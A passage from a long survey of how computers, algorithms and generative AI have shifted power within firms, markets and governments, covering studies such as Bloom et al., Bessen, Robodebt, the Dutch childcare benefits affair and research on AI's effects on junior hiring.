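In a 2014 study in *Management Science*, Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance. The researchers then matched the answers to a market research company's records of the firms' software, which left about 950 firms with a median of about 150 employees.

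To measure a plant manager's autonomy, the interviewers asked how much the manager could invest without head office's approval, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They counted workers as autonomous if they mostly decided both their own pace and who did which task. They measured span of control by asking how many people reported directly to the plant manager.

The study covered three technologies. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a company's orders, stocks, deliveries, staffing and finances into one system, which should make knowledge easier for managers to get. Software for computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) should do the same for production workers. Intranets, the private data networks that connect a company's sites, should make communication easier.

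| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy | Workers' autonomy | Plant manager's span of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Higher by 0.19 standard deviations | Not part of the main test | Not part of the main test |
| CAD/CAM | Not part of the main test | 10 percentage points more likely | About 28% more direct reports |
| Intranet | Lower by 0.19 standard deviations | 4 percentage points less likely, but not statistically significant | No clear difference |

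These comparisons adjust for industry, country, firm size, employees' education and the number of computers per employee. The CAD/CAM result for workers is large, given that workers mostly controlled the pace of work in only about 11% of cases. The effects on plant managers are modest. Bloom and colleagues calculate that if ERP spread to another 20% of firms, average autonomy would rise by 0.038 standard deviations. They call this substantial because a 38% increase in the share of employees with degrees is associated with the same change. But the comparison may only mean that education also has a small effect.

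The number of computers per employee had no clear relation to plant managers' autonomy. The theory predicts this, because a computer both stores knowledge and carries messages. These two functions may also help explain why earlier researchers, who often treated computing as a single thing, disagreed so much about whether it centralized decisions.

Two other theories fit the results less well. If computers mainly helped plants coordinate with one another, both ERP and intranets should have been associated with more autonomy for plant managers. If they mainly helped head office find out what was happening at the plants, both should have been associated with less autonomy.

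### Using telephone-line prices to argue for causation

Firms that give plant managers more freedom may differ in other ways that also lead them to buy certain software. Bloom and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm adopts a technology but should not otherwise affect the outcome.

For intranets, they used the price of leased lines, the permanent connections that firms rented from telephone companies. Prices differed between countries, partly because governments had opened their telephone markets to competition at different speeds. High prices should matter most in industries that rely heavily on intranets. If intranets centralize decisions, plant managers in those industries, compared with managers in other industries, should have more autonomy in countries where lines are expensive, such as Poland, than in countries where they are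 cheap, such as Sweden. They found this pattern in the data.

For ERP, the researchers used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the market leader, is based. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and their plant managers had more autonomy. Distance predicted whether a firm had SAP's software but not whether it had a rival's, and it did not predict firm size or the use of intranets. This makes it less likely that distance was a proxy for some general difference between regions.

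But the estimated effects are implausibly large. By this method, ERP raises a plant manager's autonomy by 1.9 standard deviations and an intranet lowers it by 2.8. These effects are about ten and fifteen times those in the simpler comparison. An intranet alone would turn one of the most decentralized plants into one of the most centralized. Neither instrument predicts adoption strongly, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge, and the ERP estimate comes from only 161 firms.

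The simpler comparison is more convincing because the two technologies have opposite signs. Firms with ERP were also more likely to have an intranet, so a hidden cause that made firms both modern and decentralized should have linked both technologies to more decentralization. The evidence is therefore reasonably good on the direction of the effects but poor on their size.

### More autonomy under closer observation

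The study contradicts any version of the reinforcement hypothesis in which the kind of technology makes no difference. Head office has authority over the plants, yet ERP was associated with plants making more decisions. This result is also evidence against the 1958 forecast that better information would move decisions to the top.

Delegation is weaker evidence against the idea that computers serve whoever is in charge. Head office may delegate a decision because the new system lets it see the results, an objection James Emery raised to earlier claims about decentralization. In a separate survey of German and Polish firms, computing managers thought ERP improved information for top and middle managers to about the same degree. A plant manager might therefore approve a larger investment than before while head office monitored the plant's costs daily.

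At Golden Triangle, by contrast, a shared database controlled by the corporate accountants took power from the divisions. Who controls the data and who designs the system can therefore matter as much as the type of software, but Bloom and colleagues did not measure who chose the systems.

They also interviewed most firms only once, so they could not tell whether ERP had made decentralized firms more decentralized and centralized firms more centralized, as the reinforcement hypothesis predicts. They found that firms with ERP were more likely to have several plants. Top managers in such a firm may decide less about each plant but still control a larger company.

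### Superstar firms and concentrated industries

Computers may also change a company's position relative to its rivals. Industry concentration is the share of an industry's sales held by its largest firms, often the top four. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) calculated it for 676 American industries between 1982 and 2012, using a government census that covers about 80% of employment.

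On average, industries became more concentrated. The largest firms' share of sales grew faster than their share of jobs, but firms with more than 5,000 employees still increased their share of American employment from 28% in 1987 to 34% in 2016.

Autor and colleagues call the leaders "superstar" firms. These firms are more productive than their rivals and charge more relative to their costs (they have higher markups), so a smaller share of the value they create goes to their workers. Suppose workers receive 70% of this value at ordinary firms and 50% at superstars. If the superstars grow from half of an industry to 80% of it, the workers' share across the industry falls from 60% to 54%, even though no firm has changed the share it pays its own workers. The census data fit this account. Most of the fall in labour's share of income came from business moving between firms, and this shift was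 largest where concentration had risen most.

Several causes could produce this pattern. Foreign trade and online price comparison may have made customers quicker to leave an expensive firm. This tougher competition would concentrate the industry by sending more business to the most productive firm. Some services, such as social networks, may favour large firms because they become more useful as more people join. Software may also favour large firms because writing it is expensive but using it for more customers costs little. Or the government may have become less strict about mergers and other conduct that limits competition.

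Autor and colleagues doubt that weak antitrust enforcement is the main cause. Concentration followed a similar trend in Europe, where the authorities had been tougher on large firms, and the industries where it rose most also had faster growth in productivity and innovation. They rightly call this evidence partial, because a firm can become a leader by being more efficient and then use its position to keep others out.

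National figures can also give the wrong idea of how much choice customers have. If ten towns of equal size each have one independent shop, the top four firms have 40% of national sales. If a chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the sales in each, the top four firms' share rises to 65%, even though customers in every town now have two shops to choose from instead of one.

Economists disagree about how far this happened in the United States, and about whether local markets became more or less concentrated as national concentration rose. The answer matters a great deal for prices but less for the chain's power over its suppliers, because a manufacturer that once dealt with ten shopkeepers now has to deal with one company that makes half of all sales.

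### Software that firms keep to themselves

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, used instrumental variables in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020) and attributed most of the rise in industry concentration to proprietary software, which firms write or commission for their own use. The top four firms in each industry benefited disproportionately. Firms were spending about $250 billion a year on such software.

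Bessen (2023) argues in *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* that these systems help firms manage complexity. Older mass production cut costs by selling everyone much the same thing. Walmart's systems let each store keep track of more than 100,000 products and adjust its stock quickly as demand changes. Large banks use customers' transaction records to tailor credit offers to each borrower. A smaller firm might have a better product but no comparable way to sell many products to many kinds of customer.

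A rival cannot simply buy such a system, which combines software with data, equipment and new ways of organizing work. Its complexity also makes it hard to copy. In the past, technology often spread because leading firms licensed it, or because employees left and took the knowledge elsewhere. Bessen thinks it now spreads much more slowly.

Bessen's book *The New Goliaths* extends the argument to slow growth and rising inequality. The New York Journal of Books' review objects that the book blames too many problems on a single cause, which is a reasonable criticism of the broader argument. The narrower claim about concentration has better support, although large firms may also buy more software because they are already growing.

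### Dell, Walmart and Amazon

Applied to markets, the reinforcement hypothesis is that leading firms keep their position, so rising concentration alone cannot confirm it. Concentration rises if four new firms with 60% of sales replace four leaders that held 40%, even though all the old leaders have lost their position. The same four firms can also stay on top for decades with 40% of sales, without any change in concentration.

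In some well-known cases the older firms did not remain leaders. Kraemer and King's example of a newcomer that forced them to change is Dell, which sold computers directly to customers and assembled them after receiving the orders. Dell could therefore avoid holding large stocks of finished machines, which lose value fast, but it relied on moving information quickly between buyers, factories and suppliers.

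Walmart used its computer systems to predict what shoppers would want, and in the 1990s it displaced Sears and Kmart as the leading American general retailer. It was no longer a start-up by then, but it was still a challenger to Sears. Amazon, which began as an online bookseller, built its business around computers from the start and later displaced several of the largest established retailers.

The older retailers could buy computers too. One possible reason they fell behind is that a company that uses computers to serve the people already in charge may automate its old business while a newcomer builds a different one. If so, reinforcing existing power inside a firm could weaken the firm against its rivals. This would fit both the research on offices and what happened to the older retailers, but it is an inference from separate bodies of evidence that no study cited here tested together.

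Other cases fit the reinforcement hypothesis better. Bessen says four big banks used their systems to push aside hundreds of smaller ones in the credit card business. Famous companies are also a biased sample, because people remember Amazon and forget the online shops that failed. A fairer test is to count how often leaders lost their place across many industries.

### Turnover among industry leaders after 2000

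In *Declining Industrial Disruption*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021) estimated the chance that a firm among the top four in its industry by sales would no longer be in that group four years later. This chance rose until about 2000 and then fell sharply. Kevin Michel, summarizing the research for the policy organization SSTI, reports the same reversal among the 100 largest firms.

By 2023, Bessen put the overall rate at half its level in 2000. That comparison exaggerates the change from earlier decades because it starts from a peak at the height of the dot-com boom. The figures for banks compare whole decades. Leading banks became safer, as their four-year rate fell by about a third, from 14.9% in the 1990s to 10.1% in the 2010s. Over roughly the same period, the top four banks increased their share of the market from 14% to 20%.

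Even at the lower 2010s rate, a top-four bank would have about a 41% chance of losing its place within five four-year periods, or twenty years. At the 1990s rate, the chance would be about 55%. These figures assume that the risk is constant and the same for every leader, but the largest bank is probably safer than the fourth largest.

Bessen and colleagues compared leading firms with those just below them. As turnover among the leaders fell, the gap in spending on proprietary software grew very large, while the gaps in mergers, research spending and lobbying did not widen. The researchers conclude that software explains most of the decline in turnover and that the relationship appears to be causal. They also found that higher markups went with more turnover among leaders. High markups may be a sign of weak competition at a given moment, but they do not show that the same firms will keep their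 lead.

The measure misses challengers from outside an industry. The top four newspaper companies could keep their ranking while the whole industry lost readers and advertisers to the internet, and they would still count as successful incumbents. The figures may therefore overstate how secure leading firms were.

Start-ups also appear to have found it harder to grow. According to Bessen, firms grew half as fast after 2000 as equally productive firms had in the 1980s and 1990s. The typical time between a start-up's founding and its first major round of investment rose from 0.9 years in 2006 to 2.5 years in 2020, even though investors had plenty of money. Bessen accepts that other things slowed start-ups too, including contracts that stop employees from moving to a competitor.

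The slowdown coincided with weaker growth across the American economy. The IMF's *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (2024) reports that output per hour grew by about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but by less than 1.5% in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. It links the decline to fewer new firms and larger incumbents. This is compatible with the finding that concentrating industries were more productive than others, because leading firms can improve while making it harder for other productive firms to expand, which may slow growth across the economy.

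Computers had been spreading for decades before turnover began to fall, so the theory that they always protect incumbents cannot explain the timing. Victor Manuel Bennett, writing for the Strategic Management Society, describes a different measure, of how well firms hold on to their advantage. It was highest in the mid-1980s, fell until about 2000 and then rose again, whereas the theory would predict a steady rise.

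A better explanation is that firms' access to computing changed. Almost any firm could buy personal computers, packaged software and internet access, and incumbents could not stop their rivals from doing so. Proprietary systems, however, gave their owners an advantage that others could not buy. Control over data strengthened this advantage. Large banks, for example, made it hard for customers to move their records to new financial firms.

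Cloud computing restored some of that access. Amazon turned its internal computing systems into Amazon Web Services, which lets other firms rent computers and software instead of building their own. Bessen cites research showing that cloud services help productive start-ups grow. But a start-up that builds its business on one provider's system may find it hard to leave, so it can become a stronger competitor in its own industry while growing more dependent on that provider.

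## Predictive algorithms over citizens and workers, 2010 to 2025

Organizations also use software to make decisions about individuals, such as whether a student gets a grant or a driver gets a fare. The surveys of American cities showed which services governments computerized, but not whether residents lost influence, and later cases provide better evidence on that. Some involve predictions, such as who will commit another crime, while others involve only a fixed rule that a computer applies to everyone.

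### How discretion moved to system designers

Front-line discretion is the freedom of caseworkers, clerks, police officers and other staff to decide individual cases. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued that in large Dutch agencies much of this freedom had passed to the people who design computer systems. They described this shift in three stages.

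In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and use their own judgement. The officials who awarded Dutch student grants knew most of the applicants. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head might decide that a student he saw arrive by car needed no grant.

In a screen-level bureaucracy, the computer does most of the assessment and officials enter data or approve the result. The grants department installed its first computers in the mid-1960s. Automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it, so officials had fewer and fewer choices. By the early 1980s they mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's result. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, staff typed in forms and nobody looked at a case unless the student objected.

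In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles an ordinary case. Applicants enter their own data, and the remaining staff maintain the systems, answer questions and deal with objections. Dutch speeding fines moved in this direction after 1990. Before then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate, a computer sent a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

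Designers have discretion because they must turn vague laws into exact rules that a program can follow. The people who built the grants system had to decide exactly how to calculate travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's mistake can affect everyone who applies, not just one caseworker's clients.

This looks like the old forecast that technicians would gain power, but Bovens and Zouridis thought an agency would change in this way only if managers who wanted efficiency backed its legal experts and designers. They did not examine whether designers won disputes with those managers. The evidence that front-line staff lost discretion is therefore stronger than the evidence that designers gained power. Some citizens gained too, since the student's car could not count against them when the computer had no information about it.

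Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to agencies that apply detailed rules to thousands of similar cases. Even in these agencies, staff keep some discretion. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) cites research in which staff kept some freedom to interpret the rules but concealed it, and notes that officials can influence a decision through the information they enter.

A decision by one government agency can become data for others. Computers decide about 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns submitted each year, and the resulting income figures go into a national database that other agencies use for means-tested benefits. Someone who thinks a benefit is wrong may therefore have to persuade a different agency to correct its records.

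### Robodebt in Australia

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began using tax records to find people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, averaged a person's annual income across the fortnights of the year, although their entitlement depended on what they had earned in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Averaged over the year, their income appears to be A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, they appear to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. They owe nothing, but the department demands A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850.

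Payslips could expose the mistake, but the department left recipients to find them. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* explains that the system moved the burden of proving whether a debt existed from the agency to the recipient. The official inquiry's report, in a passage reposted by Self-Employed Australia, criticizes the department for expecting people to establish their earnings from up to five years earlier when nobody had warned them to keep the evidence. This shifted power to the agency, which could now demand money without first showing that anyone owed it.

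According to the Senate committee report *Accountability and justice*, the government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

The usual checks on the department did not stop the Robodebt scheme. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that income averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, so the ruling helped only the person who brought the case.

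The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also examined the scheme in 2017. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found in its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. An outside reviewer who depends on an agency for information can therefore end up making the agency's conduct look acceptable.

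In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely from averages. That month it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt against Deanna Amato, a recipient who had sued, was unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the debts based on averaging to zero. A new government set up the Royal Commission in 2022. In July 2023 Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

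Holding individuals responsible took longer. In June 2024, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it (The New Daily, *Anti-corruption watchdog won't pursue robodebt referrals*, 2024). It later changed course, and in March 2026 it announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). It referred neither for prosecution because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

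In June 2026 a judge approved a further robodebt settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The new payments are due before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The payments cannot undo all the harm, since some welfare recipients went without food or died by suicide.

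### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay childcare benefits they could not afford to lose. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to reclaim a whole year's benefit, which for some families came to tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 the authority also used a risk model to choose which applications staff should check. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Staff who reviewed high-scoring applications did not know why the model had selected them, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

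The model was only part of the problem. In one of the best-known cases, in 2014, investigators stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. The model influenced who came under suspicion, but families faced all-or-nothing repayments because of how officials and judges read the law. Nobody knows how many families would have escaped if the authority had chosen its cases at random.

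The National Ombudsman criticized the authority's treatment of the 300 families in August 2017. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, had upheld the harsh repayments for years before reversing its position in October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. It had promised affected parents €30,000 each, but officials were still processing individual claims years later.

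| | Robodebt, counted from the April 2015 pilot | Childcare benefits, counted from the 2014 case |
|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman reports | 2 years | 3 years |
| Government or court abandons the disputed rule | 4½ years | 5 years |
| Public inquiry reports | 8 years | 6 years |

In both countries, the agency gained power over citizens for several years and then lost much of it to bodies it did not control. Neither reversal was automatic, since the Dutch court sided with the agency for years and Australia's Royal Commission came only after voters had replaced the government that ran the scheme.

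### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Chinese police face much weaker checks from courts and voters. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether facial recognition helps the police prevent unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and matched these with records of AI purchases by the police and other security agencies. They compared China's prefectures, the districts between a province and a county.

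Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were mainly responding to it rather than preparing for it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Police departments that had bought AI later hired fewer people, and more of their new recruits worked at desks.

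Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have increased both unrest and police budgets. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrumental variable. Storms or heavy rain can affect whether people gather, especially on days of unrest elsewhere in China, but should not otherwise affect police purchases. This method gave a larger effect, 0.35 to 0.38, but it involves splitting the data at random, and the median result from 100 splits was only 0.24. The evidence that unrest led to purchases is fairly good, but the true effect is probably closer to the simpler estimate.

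Police buy facial recognition where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused the unrest. To test whether the purchases worked, Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather that usually goes with more unrest, and found that it had less effect in prefectures that already had more police AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Combining AI with more cameras reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

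The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost nothing to about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no statistically significant effect, which Beraja and colleagues take as evidence that police use was responsible. The comparison gives that conclusion some support, but the police estimate is too imprecise to rule out that police and non-police AI had similar effects.

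Although the weather was random, prefectures had not bought AI at random, and those that invested heavily in facial recognition may also have used more informants or put more pressure on activists. Accounting for police hiring changed the result little, but the study could not measure every form of repression.

The firms that supplied the police also gained. Within two years of winning their first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, they had developed about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the government and its suppliers strengthen each other, since the contracts give firms money and data to build better systems.

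The study provides much less evidence about national power. The main analysis left out contracts signed by the central and provincial governments, including almost 40% of the security contracts in the heavily policed region of Xinjiang. It also removed changes common to all prefectures, so it could not detect a system that reduced unrest across the whole country. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Theories of lasting authoritarian control concern whether anyone could still replace the national leadership, which a count of local protests does not measure.

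### Judges who departed from risk scores

Professionals with enough standing can ignore a prediction. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, 2019) studies judges in Virginia, where courts began using scores in the early 2000s to predict whether a convicted person would offend again. The state wanted judges to send fewer low-risk, nonviolent offenders to prison.

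The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But judges often departed from the recommendations, particularly by showing leniency to young defendants, whom the algorithm rated as high-risk largely because of their age. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores had reduced reoffending.

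Stevenson had found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made judges consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Release decisions changed at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits.

These findings contradict any claim that predictive algorithms always take discretion away from professionals. They conflict less with Bovens and Zouridis, who excluded this kind of work from their argument. Judges have secure positions and legal independence, and the scores were only advice. The findings also fit the reinforcement hypothesis, since judges already dominated the courtroom and continued to do so.

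A formal right to disagree does not ensure that officials will use it, however. The Dutch grants officials of the early 1980s could also reject the computer's proposal, but they seldom did more than press the button. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on another group of officials who made the most errors when an expert system gave them incomplete support, because they relied on it too heavily.

### Algorithmic management

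Few employees have a judge's independence. Algorithmic management means using software for some or all of a manager's work of instructing, monitoring and evaluating staff. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about it for *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025).

| Country | Firms using at least one such tool |
|---|---|
| United States | 90% |
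| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% |
| Japan | 40% |

These figures cover software ranging from programs that record working hours to ones that recommend whom to reward, and not all of it uses AI. A firm with one scheduling tool counts the same as one that automates most supervision. The survey is therefore good evidence that such tools are common, but not that they have given managers more power.

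The managers often said that the tools improved their decisions and made their jobs more satisfying. Many also had concerns, including that it was unclear who was responsible when a tool made a mistake and that the tools' reasoning was hard to follow. The OECD did not survey the workers under these managers, so it could not compare the two groups' experiences.

Control is more direct in gig work, where an app assigns each job and customers' ratings can determine who gets the next one. Li and Xiang (2024), in *Reducing organizational inequalities associated with algorithmic controls*, reviewed research on how workers respond. Some Uber drivers log off frequently, stay in residential areas or turn off driver mode in certain places to avoid unwanted trips. Airbnb hosts study online forums, technical documents and competitors' profiles to work out what affects their ratings. Other workers negotiate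 with customers for better ratings.

Employees outside the gig economy do similar things. Li and Xiang cite research on web journalists and legal professionals who ignored algorithmic assessments, disputed the calculations or changed the input data to get the score they wanted.

These tactics resemble those of the machinists who turned down the dials on their automated tools. The tactics let workers keep some control over their day, but are not evidence that workers have gained control over the system. A driver who avoids bad trips still works under rules the company can change overnight, and is easier to replace than a skilled machinist. Li and Xiang also note that workers often do not understand how an algorithm evaluates them, so they may be guessing which tactics will help.

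Some drivers have used the courts to get that information. One group began legal action against Uber in 2020, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the company to tell them more about automated decisions that had affected them, including decisions to remove some of the drivers from the app.

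## Generative AI inside firms and public agencies, 2023 to 2026

Uber's drivers went to court over software that judged their work. Generative AI can also do part of the work, by producing text, computer code and other content. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the research on generative AI at work has measured productivity, which can rise without workers gaining influence, pay or job security. A clerk who writes twice as many letters may earn the same, have no more say over what the letters contain and be easier to replace.

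### Who gained from an AI assistant in customer support

The most detailed early evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which followed 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by text chat for a large business software company. Different staff received an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies, which staff could use, edit or ignore.

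With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced staff resolved about 30% more, and those with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled staff became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also suggests that AI can disrupt the routines of top performers. But novices do not always gain most. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (Shirangi and Pittinsky, 2026) cites a telemarketing study in which AI helped highly skilled workers much more than it helped others.

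It is less clear who captured the gain in customer support, because the researchers had no data on pay. Managers told them that some staff had probably earned larger bonuses, which depended on speed and the share of issues resolved. The managers also warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. A novice who handles 30% more chats could therefore end up with the old bonus and a more demanding job. The company's gain is clearer, since the researchers roughly calculated that it could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer working hours.

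Staff did benefit in other ways. Customers treated them more politely, and fewer of the newer staff left. Staff also kept some of their improvement when the assistant broke down, so they had learned something they could presumably take to another employer.

The assistant's effect on staff influence is ambiguous. Customers had asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats, and with the assistant they did so about a quarter less often, so staff may have settled more problems themselves. But staff also followed the assistant's suggestions more closely over time, and novices began to write more like the top performers. It is unclear whether staff gain any freedom when they resolve complaints by sending replies that the company's system proposed.

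The top performers may have got the worst deal, because their chats supplied many of the examples that trained the assistant, which then spread their methods to everyone else. Unlike the machinists' employers, this company could copy its experts' skill from recorded chats, without anyone having to explain their methods. Some contact centres now ask their best staff to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. This gives those staff some say over how their colleagues work, at least while the system needs correcting.

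### Fewer jobs for beginners

Even if AI helps novices most, payroll records suggest that companies want to hire fewer of them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how far AI could do or aid an occupation's tasks, not a measure of actual use.

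Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Newcomers found it harder to get hired, while people who already had a job mostly kept it. Base pay changed little with age or exposure, but the figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

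Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen describe these findings without claiming to prove that AI was the cause. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, so part of their later decline was a return to normal. But they were back at roughly their earlier relative position by late 2022 and kept falling, so the end of the boom cannot explain all of the decline.

Education is harder to rule out. The estimated gap between young workers in the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 once the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be especially good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

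The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the government's American Community Survey, where it was not statistically different from zero. There is good evidence that beginners fell behind in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms, but weaker evidence that the same happened nationally or that AI was responsible.

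*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) comes closer to isolating AI's effect by comparing firms. It uses LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, about 10,400 firms employing about 16% of the people in the data had done so. Junior employment at these firms began to fall relative to other firms at the start of 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment continued on its earlier path. Again, slower hiring explained most of the decline.

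The decline in junior employment started only a few months after ChatGPT appeared, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms had stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If so, many beginners missed out on jobs because of managers' forecasts, and the jobs could return if those forecasts were wrong. A second comparison, which tracks each firm from its first such advertisement, makes AI a more plausible cause. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8% lower after two years.

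When AI makes novices more productive, firms may need fewer of them. If each novice resolves 30% more issues and the number of issues stays the same, a support centre staffed entirely by novices needs about 77% as many people (1/1.3). AI may also take over some junior tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks exposed to AI became less common in junior job advertisements at firms that adopted AI.

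In principle, juniors could make up for this by taking on work their seniors used to do, which would probably also give them more say. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of this. Promotions of juniors rose, but by far too little to offset the fall in hiring.

### Why AI that works alone and AI that only advises favour different people

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) offers another explanation for the mixed results. It extends Garicano's model of problem-solving in a hierarchy, in which people with less knowledge become workers and people with more become "solvers", who work on the problems that workers bring them.

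Ide and Talamàs add AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. All the agents have the same fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can do the job of a worker or a solver, whereas non-autonomous ones can only give advice.

An example with invented numbers shows why this difference matters. Suppose a worker can solve 50% of problems and a solver can solve 90%, and answering a question takes a fifth as long as working on a problem. Each worker brings the solver the half they can't solve, which takes up a tenth of the solver's time, so one solver can support ten workers. Together they solve nine problems in the time the ten workers would solve five alone. If each worker earns the value of 0.6 problems, the value of three problems is left for the solver.

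Suppose we now add AI agents that work at the same speed as people, and that each worker or agent can have only one adviser. An autonomous agent's time costs as much as it could produce working alone, because its owner could always use it that way. An agent that can only advise has no such alternative use, so its price falls to almost nothing if computing power is plentiful.

| | Worker's income | Solver's income |
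|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 50% of problems | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 70% of problems | 0.63 | 3.3 |
| AI that solves 70% of problems but can only advise | 0.70 | 2.0 |

In the second row, the solver can replace the ten workers with ten AI agents that cost 0.5 each, so no worker can earn more than 0.5. In the third row, the AI can solve more problems than the workers can, and they can get help from it instead of the solver. A worker solves 70% of problems this way and pays 0.07 for the advice. The solver still does well by supporting about 17 AI agents, each of which needs help less often than a person did. In the last row, the advice is almost free and the worker keeps the whole 0.7. The solver has to match that to attract workers and has no AI agents to replace them.

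The full model has the same pattern. "Basic" autonomous AI, which knows about as much as a worker, harms the least knowledgeable people because it competes with them and because the best solvers stop working with them and work with AI instead. "Advanced" autonomous AI helps both the least and the most knowledgeable. AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable most, but the economy produces less than it would with autonomous AI. A rule that kept AI in an advisory role would therefore reduce both inequality and output.

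The most knowledgeable people gain only while they know more than the AI. In the example, the solver, who can solve 90% of problems, could add nothing to an AI agent that solved 90% too. Ide and Talamàs mention an earlier textbook model in which machines as able as the most capable people eliminate pay inequality. Whoever owned the AI would still receive the payments for it.

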